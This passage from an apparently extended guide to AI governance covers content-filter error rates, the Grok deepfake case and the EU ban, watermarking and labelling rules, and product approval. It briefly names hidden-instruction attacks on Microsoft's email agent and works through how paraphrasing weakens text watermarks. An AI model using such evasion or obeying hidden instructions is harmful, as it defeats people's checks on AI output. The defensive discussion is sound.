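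All four dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a buyer should compare a filter's categories with its own policy before looking at scores.

Other tests of the same filters gave different results. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 filters, found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, the 2B version of ShieldGemma and the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3% of harmless ones, compared with 6.4% for Llama Guard 3. The tests used different versions and different items, so the results can all be correct. This variation is a strong reason for a buyer to test a filter on its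 own customers' messages.

PolyGuard-8B was one of the better-balanced filters in *TRACE*, missing 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, a company screening 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 broke its rules, would wrongly flag about 91,000, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary messages, because test sets often include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, but the company would have to measure the rate on its own messages to know how much lower.

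Filters for images, audio and video also block harmless content. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got a safety score of 80.3 but the worst utility score, 34.5, because it classed many harmless queries as harmful. Two of the top three systems were general-purpose models not specifically trained as filters. The best dedicated filter, OmniGuard-7B, scored 67.1 on safety, compared with 87.2 for one general-purpose model. These scores don't measure what share of ordinary customer photos a filter would block.

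Hu's items are all in English, so the results don't show how well these filters handle other languages. As with the assistant's answers, the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group, such as a shop's Polish-speaking customers, is much higher. The shop should set a pass mark for each language and test with messages written by native speakers, because translations often miss slang and insults.

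A filter's confidence can also mislead the people who rely on it. All six general models in Hu's study were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one number fitted on labelled examples, cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change any of the models' decisions.

Sending uncertain items to human reviewers helps more with some models than with others. If reviewers took the half of the items that Gemma-2-9B was least sure about, its error rate on the remaining half would be 8.4% instead of 17.3%. With the same review, OLMo-2-7B would still get 24.7% of the remaining items wrong. Few companies can afford to review half of their messages.

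Filters have other weaknesses that a better threshold won't fix. They often lack the context a clerk would have, and *TRACE* found that existing filters remain vulnerable to some attacks. Small changes to a filter's instructions can also change the errors it makes. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main error switched between flagging too much and flagging too little in four of the 12 combinations of model and test set.

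### The Grok images and the EU ban

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit ordinary photos to undress the people in them. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users needed only a picture and a few words to produce sexualised images of children. The news site Eunews reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images, including 20,000 of children. Vergnolle puts the number of images of children at 23,000 or more.

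X initially emphasised its users' responsibility, warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Grok's developer, xAI, announced technical restrictions in January. But in June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, estimated the Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million. The European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations (*Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Weiss).

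Some of the failures happened well before the images spread. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, and in one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month used the chatbot by the end of the year. A smaller company can make the same mistake by adding an image feature to an approved product without registering it as a new use.

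The Commission at first thought existing law was sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a gap. The ban they added to the AI Act has applied since December 2, 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the ban. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers and deployers face different tests:

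- A provider may not release a system intended for this purpose. It also may not release one where such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards reliably prevent the output and correct misuse.
- A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image doesn't count.

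Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion can therefore be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €140,000.

It is too early to judge enforcement of the EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps. When the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January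 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. The criticism is fair in Grok's case, because the Digital Services Act already applied to X. But that law's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms, while the new ban also covers small websites built solely for digitally undressing people and any other company that releases an image tool.

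### Testing an image tool before release

Suppose the furniture retailer plans a tool that adds its sofas to customers' photos of their living rooms. Some photos will include people, and if the tool uses a general image model and accepts written instructions, someone could ask it to undress them. As the tool's provider, the retailer would need adequate safeguards even though nobody intends the tool to produce nude images.

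The law's recitals, which explain its articles, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The law sets no numerical threshold, so the retailer has to choose one and justify it.

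The retailer's best option is to build a narrower tool. If customers can only pick a sofa from a menu, not type instructions, and the software changes only the patch of floor where the sofa will stand, most misuse becomes impossible.

If the retailer keeps the text box, it needs far more testing. Even if 3,000 independent attempts to produce a prohibited image all fail, the true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, 20,000 attempts at misuse a year would produce about 20 such images. The retailer therefore needs a report button, a person on duty and a way to switch the tool off. It can test all three by filing a mock report on a Sunday evening and timing the response.

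When testing with images of adults, the retailer can use photos of staff who have explicitly consented, or of people who don't exist. For child sexual abuse material, the law allows evaluation only where national law provides a defence, so the retailer needs legal advice before it tests anything. It can test the input filter with the image model disconnected, so that any request the filter misses produces no image.

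The test set should also include photos the tool should accept, such as a nude painting above the sofa, a parent breastfeeding or a child in a swimsuit. Otherwise a filter that rejects every photo with bare skin would pass. The law firm William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), written before the final text, advises providers to document the misuse they could foresee and how they would respond to incidents. The retailer can put both in its impact assessment.

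### The free-expression objection

Critics of moderation argue that filters suppress lawful expression and that fines encourage over-blocking. A provider that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover for missing an image, but no penalty for blocking a painting, has a strong reason to set a low threshold for blocking. The intimate-image ban is especially difficult to apply because a filter may recognise a realistic nude but can't detect whether the person consented, so many providers will probably block consensual images too. Over-blocking can also affect some groups more than others, as Hu's example of the coming-out story suggests.

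The European Parliament and Council reply in the recitals that the ban is a justified and proportionate limit on free expression. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes depictions they consented to, and requires systems built for other purposes to have only reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule on intimate images doesn't cover edits, such as a new background, that don't increase nudity or change the sexual activity shown.

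A cautious filter suits this ban because the loss of some lawful images is small compared with the harm to people who never agreed to appear in such pictures. This reasoning doesn't extend to a broad rule against "offensive" content, where people disagree about what counts as a violation and a missed one usually does less damage.

The objection is stronger when the government does the blocking. OMB presumes that using AI to block protected speech or limit its reach is a high-impact use. The presumption therefore applies to showing a comment to fewer people, even if the comment stays online. For high-impact uses, agencies must provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

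Suppose an agency receives 200,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the lawful ones. If the agency hides flagged comments automatically, it excludes lawful comments from about 1,000 people. Reading 1,000 comments at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, so the agency can easily have a person check every flag before hiding any comments.

A private company has more freedom to block content than a government agency, because the US Constitution's protection of free speech restricts only the government. Customers lose almost nothing if a furniture shop's assistant refuses to write political jokes. Over-blocking matters much more if people depend on the service, for example to report abuse or ask about a medicine. Such a service should block messages only as a last resort, and should pass doubtful ones to a person or attach a warning instead.

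Defenders of moderation also argue that it can protect expression. Someone who expects strangers to turn their photos into pornography may stop posting. The posts they never make don't appear in any log, so a count of wrongly blocked messages captures only part of moderation's effect on expression.

### When the vendor supplies the filter

Many organisations use a filter that comes with the model and change its settings. Suppose staff complain that the vendor's filter mistakes photos of damaged mattresses for sexual content, and someone at the retailer switches it from strict to lenient. If the sofa tool uses the same setting, the retailer has weakened its main protection against intimate images, and the vendor's test results for the strict setting no longer apply to the product.

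Under the EU ban, the retailer must make sure its own tool has adequate safeguards, whoever built the filter. The vendor has the same duty for any system it releases itself. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are mostly exempt. The sofa tool isn't high-risk, but a similar agreement would prevent arguments later.

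| Task | Vendor | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | State which harms the filter covers | Add controls for the rest of its policy |
| Accuracy | Supply error rates for each setting and language | Test the chosen setting on its own content |
| Changes | Give notice before updating the filter | Approve and record every change of setting |
| Failures | Correct faults in the filter | Handle complaints and stop the tool if necessary |

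The retailer shouldn't rely on the vendor's notice alone. It could run the same 2,000 harmless items through the filter every night. If the filter usually flags 20 of them and suddenly flags 40, its false positive rate has probably doubled. The retailer could also run a similar set of prohibited requests to detect an update that made the filter too lenient. It should treat any loosening of a filter as a significant modification and repeat the relevant tests before customers use the new setting.

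## Marking and labelling synthetic content

A content filter can keep the furniture retailer's sofa tool from producing nude images, but a picture that passes the filter can still mislead people. For example, a letting agent could add a sofa to a photo of an empty flat and advertise the flat as furnished. For such cases, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to mark its system's output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to label deepfakes and some AI-written text with a disclosure people can see or hear.

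### Who marks and who labels

| | Marking, Article 50(2) | Labelling, Article 50(4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is responsible | The provider of the system | The deployer that uses it professionally |
| What it covers | AI-generated or altered text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| What it requires | A machine-readable marking and a way to detect it | A visible or audible label that people notice without special tools |
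| Main exceptions | Standard editing and other minor changes | Text with human review and editorial responsibility |
| Start date | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market before August 2 | August 2, 2026 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the two marking dates. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that deployers got no delay. Companies don't have to mark or label pictures they generated before August 2. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the labelling duty applies to an older AI-written text if a company publishes it after that date.

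The retailer is the provider of the sofa tool, so it has to mark the pictures. A customer who tries out a sofa at home doesn't have to label anything, because the Act exempts personal use. The letting agent is a deployer and has to label the picture of the flat.

The Commission exempts grammar correction, translation, blurring a face and minor colour changes from the marking duty. It requires marks on AI-written summaries, and on pictures where AI has replaced a face or added an object in a way that changes the meaning. The duty does not cover computer code or single words.

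The legal definition of a deepfake covers realistic objects, places and events as well as people, and the Commission includes things that don't exist but plausibly could. Content can qualify even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the retailer advertises a real sofa against an AI-generated living room, the picture isn't a deepfake as long as it doesn't mislead people about the sofa, but it can count as one if the AI makes the fabric look thicker than it is. Labelling a misleading advertisement wouldn't make it legal.

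A company that only commissions an advertisement, and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, isn't the deployer. If the retailer tells the agency to generate the pictures with AI, it probably shares the responsibility, so the contract should name the party that adds the label. The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies.

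### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date a photo was taken. The main open standard for recording how a file was made comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use it.

A C2PA record contains statements about a file, for example that an AI model created it or that a particular program cropped it. It also contains a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's content, and a digital signature with a certificate that identifies the signer.

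To verify the record, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, checks that the signature matches the certificate, and checks that the certificate traces back to a trusted issuer. If someone has changed even one pixel without updating the record, the hashes won't match.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that its content hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is truthful. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, and the resulting file would have a valid record for a camera photo.

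The records are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they resize a picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion and re-saving as other causes. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the picture.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive if the metadata is lost. To watermark an image, software makes tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that a detector can find but people can't see. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, OpenAI embeds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in its images. Google DeepMind designed it to survive screenshots, resizing and compression.

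In plain text, the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green". The system then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later identify and count the green tokens.

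In ordinary text, about half the tokens will be green by chance. In 200 tokens, that means 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. If a detector finds 130 green tokens, then:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Chance produces a score this high in about one text in 90,000. A newspaper that checked 9,000 human-written letters of this length would have about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

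The result depends heavily on length. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 3 for a 100-token text, which happens by chance in about one in 740 texts. For a 400-token text, z is 6, which happens by chance in about one in a billion.

Editing weakens the signal. If someone replaces a random 30% of the 200 tokens, only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the pairs remain intact, because each check depends on a token and the one before it. The surplus of green tokens falls from 30 to about 15 and z falls to about 2.1, a score that about one in 50 texts would reach by chance. The signal also weakens if someone pastes the original 200 tokens into a human-written article. With 2,000 tokens in total, z for the whole article is only about 1.3.

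Factual text is harder to watermark because the model has fewer words to choose from. If only 57% of the tokens are green, a detector needs about 920 tokens to reach the same z of 4.2. A list of delivery dates and order numbers may never carry a usable watermark.

### How Claude's text watermark works

The green-word scheme is only an illustration, because current commercial systems use more refined methods. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words that fit about equally well. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding words. In SynthID-Text, several candidate words compete in knockout rounds, and the key determines the winners. The detector checks whether a text uses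 the words the key would tend to favour.

The method doesn't favour a fixed set of words, so readers shouldn't notice a change in style. To test this, Google DeepMind watermarked some of the replies from its Gemini model and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked replies.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through another company's cloud service. Its list of supported models now includes many older ones, but on six of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A retailer that makes its assistant's answers more predictable could therefore weaken the watermark without knowing it.

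Claude also attaches C2PA records to the files it creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. United Nations University notes that Anthropic has announced no marks for audio or video, because Claude doesn't generate either natively. If the retailer uses Claude to write a radio advertisement and another company's system to turn it into speech, the marks on the recording have to come from that system.

A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text but doesn't establish that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a person's own text could trigger the detector after Claude has only proofread or translated it. Anthropic considers this unlikely for light proofreading, because only Claude's few corrections can carry the watermark. It is more likely for translations, because Claude chooses every word. EU law doesn't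 require marks on translations, but Claude's translations have them. A school or publisher that treats a detected watermark as proof of cheating could therefore accuse someone who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it.

Watermarks do not stop a determined deceiver. People who run an open model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, and others can rewrite the text. Watermarks are more useful for catching careless deception and for sorting the large amount of AI content that nobody has tried to disguise. A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

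### The EU Code of Practice

The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues in June 2026, turns these four requirements into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are adequate.

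Providers that sign the Code must mark most content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. This requirement covers images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs and Word documents. The two methods complement each other because metadata can record exact details but is easy to remove, while a watermark is harder to remove but can usually carry less information.

Plain text, such as a chat reply, has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, don't need one, and most of the refund assistant's answers would probably be that short. For longer answers, the retailer can rely on the model company's watermark but is still responsible for meeting the legal duty.

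The metadata only has to record whether AI generated or altered the content, with a signature and, where possible, the time. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to add the system's name and the type of edit. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets this as referring to C2PA and a related metadata standard.

Providers must also offer a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers. A provider may restrict its detector for plain text to verified experts as long as the results are less reliable. Anthropic, for example, currently lets anyone check a file for Claude's metadata, but only eligible organisations and some business customers can test text for Claude's watermark.

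Each detector usually recognises only its own provider's watermark. An editor checking a suspicious picture may therefore have to try many detectors, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If 50 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos, and their errors are independent, about 40% of genuine photos will trigger at least one false alarm.

By February 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a common way to send queries, build a shared detector, or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. The Code also allows other solutions that work comparably well. With a signpost, the editor would run one detector instead of 50, which would reduce both the work and the false alarms.

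The Code's main weakness is that it sets no maximum error rate. Providers have to test whether their marks survive cropping, compression, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A buyer should ask for the results by content type and length, because a detector that works on 1,000-word essays may fail on 200-word product descriptions.

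By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). The part for providers had 103 signatories and the part for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or the image generator Midjourney. Those two have the same legal duties as the signatories, but a company that buys from them can't assume that the Code's commitments apply.

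### Icons and placement

Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a law firm's commentary, points out that Claude adds no visible label, so a company that publishes Claude's text still has to decide whether to add one.

The Code offers deployers three free icons based on the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for more information. Deployers can design their own label if it meets the same requirements. Freshfields reports that the final version dropped an earlier draft's requirement that deployers classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted.

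People must be able to notice the label without clicking or searching for it. The placement depends on the format:

- On an image, the label should be part of the picture or appear to be on it, for example in the top right corner.
- A video needs the label at the start and after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because some people start watching halfway through.
- An audio recording needs a short spoken statement at the beginning, and a long one may need reminders.
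- For text, the label can go near the headline or at the top.

Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a less intrusive label, for instance in the opening credits. An advertisement doesn't qualify just because it is imaginative. For example, the Commission says a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers needs the ordinary label.

### The exemption for reviewed text

The exemption for reviewed text doesn't cover deepfakes, even if an editor has approved them. The labelling duty for text applies to matters of public interest, which include more than politics. Ordinary product descriptions fall outside the duty, but the Commission doesn't extend this to claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. The retailer therefore has to label an AI-written recall notice for a chair that can collapse, or have it properly reviewed. A private email to one customer doesn't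 count as published text.

The review must include fact-checking, and a reviewer acting as editor must be able to change or reject the text. The person or company with editorial responsibility must be easy to find, for example in the website's legal information. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. A new AI-written headline could count as a substantive change if it changes what the article claims.

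Supporters of the exemption can argue that readers care more about whether a text is right than about which software drafted it. If an engineer has checked a recall notice, an AI label could make customers doubt a warning they should follow. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for checking.

A publisher may have a written review policy but not carry out the review. If a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and employs two editors for eight hours each, the editors have just over three minutes per article, too little to check many facts. Bontcheva and colleagues require most signatories to describe their review process and staffing, but not to record each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. A regulator that looks only at the written policy may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone checked a particular article.

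Text can still contain the provider's watermark after human review. A journalist could detect it and accuse the retailer of hiding its use of AI, even though the law allowed the retailer to leave out the label. The retailer could answer the accusation much better with a record of who checked the text and what they changed than with a general policy.

### Experiments on visible labels

Users in several countries tested the EU's icons. They noticed all the designs, but versions with an added word such as "modified" performed significantly better. Bontcheva and colleagues don't give percentages, and people may look more closely during a test than when they scroll through the news.

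Readers can miss a label, as research on sponsored articles shows. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans found that fewer than one in ten of 242 readers recognised a sponsored article as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, about 90% of people looked at a label in the middle of the page, but only about 40% looked at one at the top. These were advertising labels from a decade ago, so the numbers don't transfer directly to AI icons, but they are a good reason to test a label on the real page, especially since the Code suggests putting it at the top of the text.

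Labels can also reduce belief in true content. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they had an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false.

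Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to an assumption that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A label such as "translated with AI and checked by an editor" might therefore reduce trust in an accurate text less than "AI-generated" would. This supports the EU's decision to offer separate icons for generated and modified content, although a single word can't describe how much an editor did.

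If only some content has labels, people may trust the rest more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) by putting warnings on false news headlines. Without any warnings, participants would have considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When half the false headlines had warnings, the figure was 16% for those with warnings and 36% for those without.

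On these numbers, labelling half the false headlines still reduces their overall sharing from 30% to 26%. If only a fifth were labelled and the same percentages held, overall sharing would rise to 32%. The actual figure would probably be lower, because fewer warnings would have a weaker effect on unlabelled headlines. The warnings marked headlines as false, not as AI-generated, but AI labels pose a similar danger because only honest deployers will add them.

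A deepfake may still influence people who notice and believe its label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. This fits the earlier finding that AI labels barely changed how persuasive policy arguments were.

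A label, like a chatbot notice, doesn't correct false content. If the retailer's AI-generated picture makes a sofa look larger than it is, the retailer should correct the picture.

### China and California

China and California also combine hidden marks with visible labels, but they divide the work differently.

| | EU | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | August 2026, with four more months for marking by older systems | September 2025 | August 2026 for AI providers, January 2027 for large platforms |
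| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Metadata in generated files; watermarks are optional | Images, audio and video |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Content that could confuse the public, including some text | The provider has to offer one, but the user can decline it |
| Platforms | The Code encourages them to preserve marks | They have to check uploads and label them | They have to show provenance data and may not knowingly remove it |

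China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) give online platforms the largest role. If a platform finds AI metadata in an upload, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the user declares the use of AI, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must also declare AI content when they publish it.

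This approach can catch content that its poster chose not to label, which the EU's deployer duty can't. But it depends on detectors that can be wrong. If a platform checks 10 million genuine photos and wrongly suspects 1% of them, it will put misleading labels on 100,000 photos. The three levels of certainty reduce the harm if viewers understand the difference between "suspected" and "generated".

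California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. A company that licenses such a system to others must require them to keep its ability to add the disclosures, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that they have removed it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

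California doesn't require ordinary deployers to label what they publish, so the retailer's sofa advertisement could need a label in Paris but not in Los Angeles. From 2028, the state will also require makers of cameras and phones to let users add provenance data to new photos. This could eventually make it easier to show that a picture is genuine, but until most cameras add the data, its absence won't prove that a picture is fake.

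A company that publishes in all three places could keep separate versions, but a single labelled version is usually simpler. The company should still check local rules on wording and placement, because a label that satisfies one law may not satisfy another.

### What to require of a deployer

Before it approves a publishing process, the retailer should check whether the marks survive its own software. It could run 60 AI-generated pictures through the website, the newsletter and the printed catalogue, and then test the finished versions. The results might look like this:

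| Version | Valid metadata | Watermark detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original file | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Website, after resizing | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Catalogue, after printing and scanning | 0 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Here the website software removes all metadata. The retailer may be able to fix this by changing a setting or resizing the pictures with a program that supports C2PA. Paper can't carry metadata, so the catalogue has to rely on the watermark and the visible label. If the retailer can't access a watermark detector, it should ask the provider to test the finished files.

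Visible labels need the same test. If a website crops a 1,600 by 900 pixel picture to a central square, it cuts 350 pixels from each side and may remove an icon in the top right corner. A label that the website displays over a picture can also disappear when someone saves the file. Testers should look at the picture on a phone, in search results and after downloading it.

One named person should make each label decision, with a deputy for weekends and holidays. For the retailer, this could be the marketing manager for pictures and the product safety manager for recall notices. If the designer, the agency and the web team each assume someone else will add the icon, the picture will be published without one.

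The person should also record why an item has no label. Writing only "exempt" isn't enough, because a later reviewer couldn't tell which exemption applied or what anyone checked.

| Item | Decision | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real sofa in an AI-generated room | No label | A comparison with an ordinary photo of the sofa, showing the same colour and proportions |
| AI-generated video of the chief executive | Label | Where the icon appears and how often |
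| AI-written recall notice | No label after review | The safety manager's name, the facts checked and the approved version |
| Unreviewed AI-written article on sustainable wood | Label | The wording and position of the label |

The record should be attached to the final version. If a copywriter uses AI to shorten the recall notice after the safety manager approves it, the publishing software should send it back for another review, because the new version may omit the sentence telling customers to stop using the chair.

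## The approval decision, its conditions and its expiry

By this stage the retailer has someone to run each safeguard, including the clerks who check refused refunds and the manager who decides on labels. Someone also has to decide whether the whole product may launch, with advice from people who gain nothing from the launch.

### Who proposes, who comments and who signs

In the applicant ranking example, the recruiters and developers propose the tool and write the assessment, and a reviewer from another department looks for gaps. A lawyer, a privacy officer and a security engineer each advise on their own subject. The head of human resources then approves or refuses deployment, because that person is accountable for hiring if the tool rejects the wrong people.

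OMB tells US federal agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept AI risks at the lowest appropriate level. It encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the results of the work the AI is meant to help with. These officials know the work and can decide quickly, but they usually also want the AI's benefits. The independent reviewer is meant to balance this, although OMB's rules would allow a reviewer who reports to the official accepting the risk. The retailer should pick a reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

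Large agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members cover areas such as cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates AI policy across the agency, but OMB doesn't require it to vote on each use. A similar board at the retailer could set limits on acceptable risk and settle disputes. It shouldn't replace the signer, because when a group approves something, each member can assume that another one read the test results.

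The experts Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed about drug development wanted technical, business and governance staff to share validation, and said that accountability can't rest with technical teams alone. One person can still sign the approval if the specialists' objections reach that person unedited.

A board also needs defined roles and a meeting schedule. The US Defense Department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommends that the department define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of its forum for resolving responsible-AI issues. Without a fixed schedule, a team with an unresolved objection can't tell how long it will wait.

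### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a review process in which employees answer a small set of factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Experts reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

A smaller number of proposals go to a separate programme for "sensitive uses". A proposal qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme handled more than 450 cases in the same 12 months and more than 1,900 since 2019, so the recent rate is roughly double the earlier average. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly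 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers identified the main risks as harmful content, inaccuracy and instructions hidden in outside material. The team then required the user's explicit approval for any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instruction gave permission. It also limited the agent to data the user could already open. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

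According to the company, testers of its image generator found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Whoever signs the approval should see this kind of trade-off in writing, because users will complain about the blocked pictures and someone may later want to loosen the filter without knowing why it was strict.

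Microsoft chose these examples itself, and the case numbers measure only how much reviewing it does. To judge the quality of the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many proposals the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped.

### Joining the approvals that already exist

Most organisations already have approvals for privacy, security and purchasing. Banks often have another, in which staff who didn't build a model check its design, data and results before the bank relies on it. If the AI review repeats these checks, the team will answer the same questions in each review and may give slightly different answers.

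The approvals can share evidence but remain separate, because each covers a different issue. A security engineer who assesses whether an attacker could get into the ranking tool has not assessed whether it ranks older applicants fairly. OMB therefore keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the existing authorisation of federal information systems, and an agency needs both.

| Existing approval | Evidence the AI review can reuse | What it still has to ask |
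| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Which personal data the system uses, and why | Can the model infer or reveal anything further? |
| Security | Access rights and the results of attacks | What could the AI do wrong with the access it is supposed to have? |
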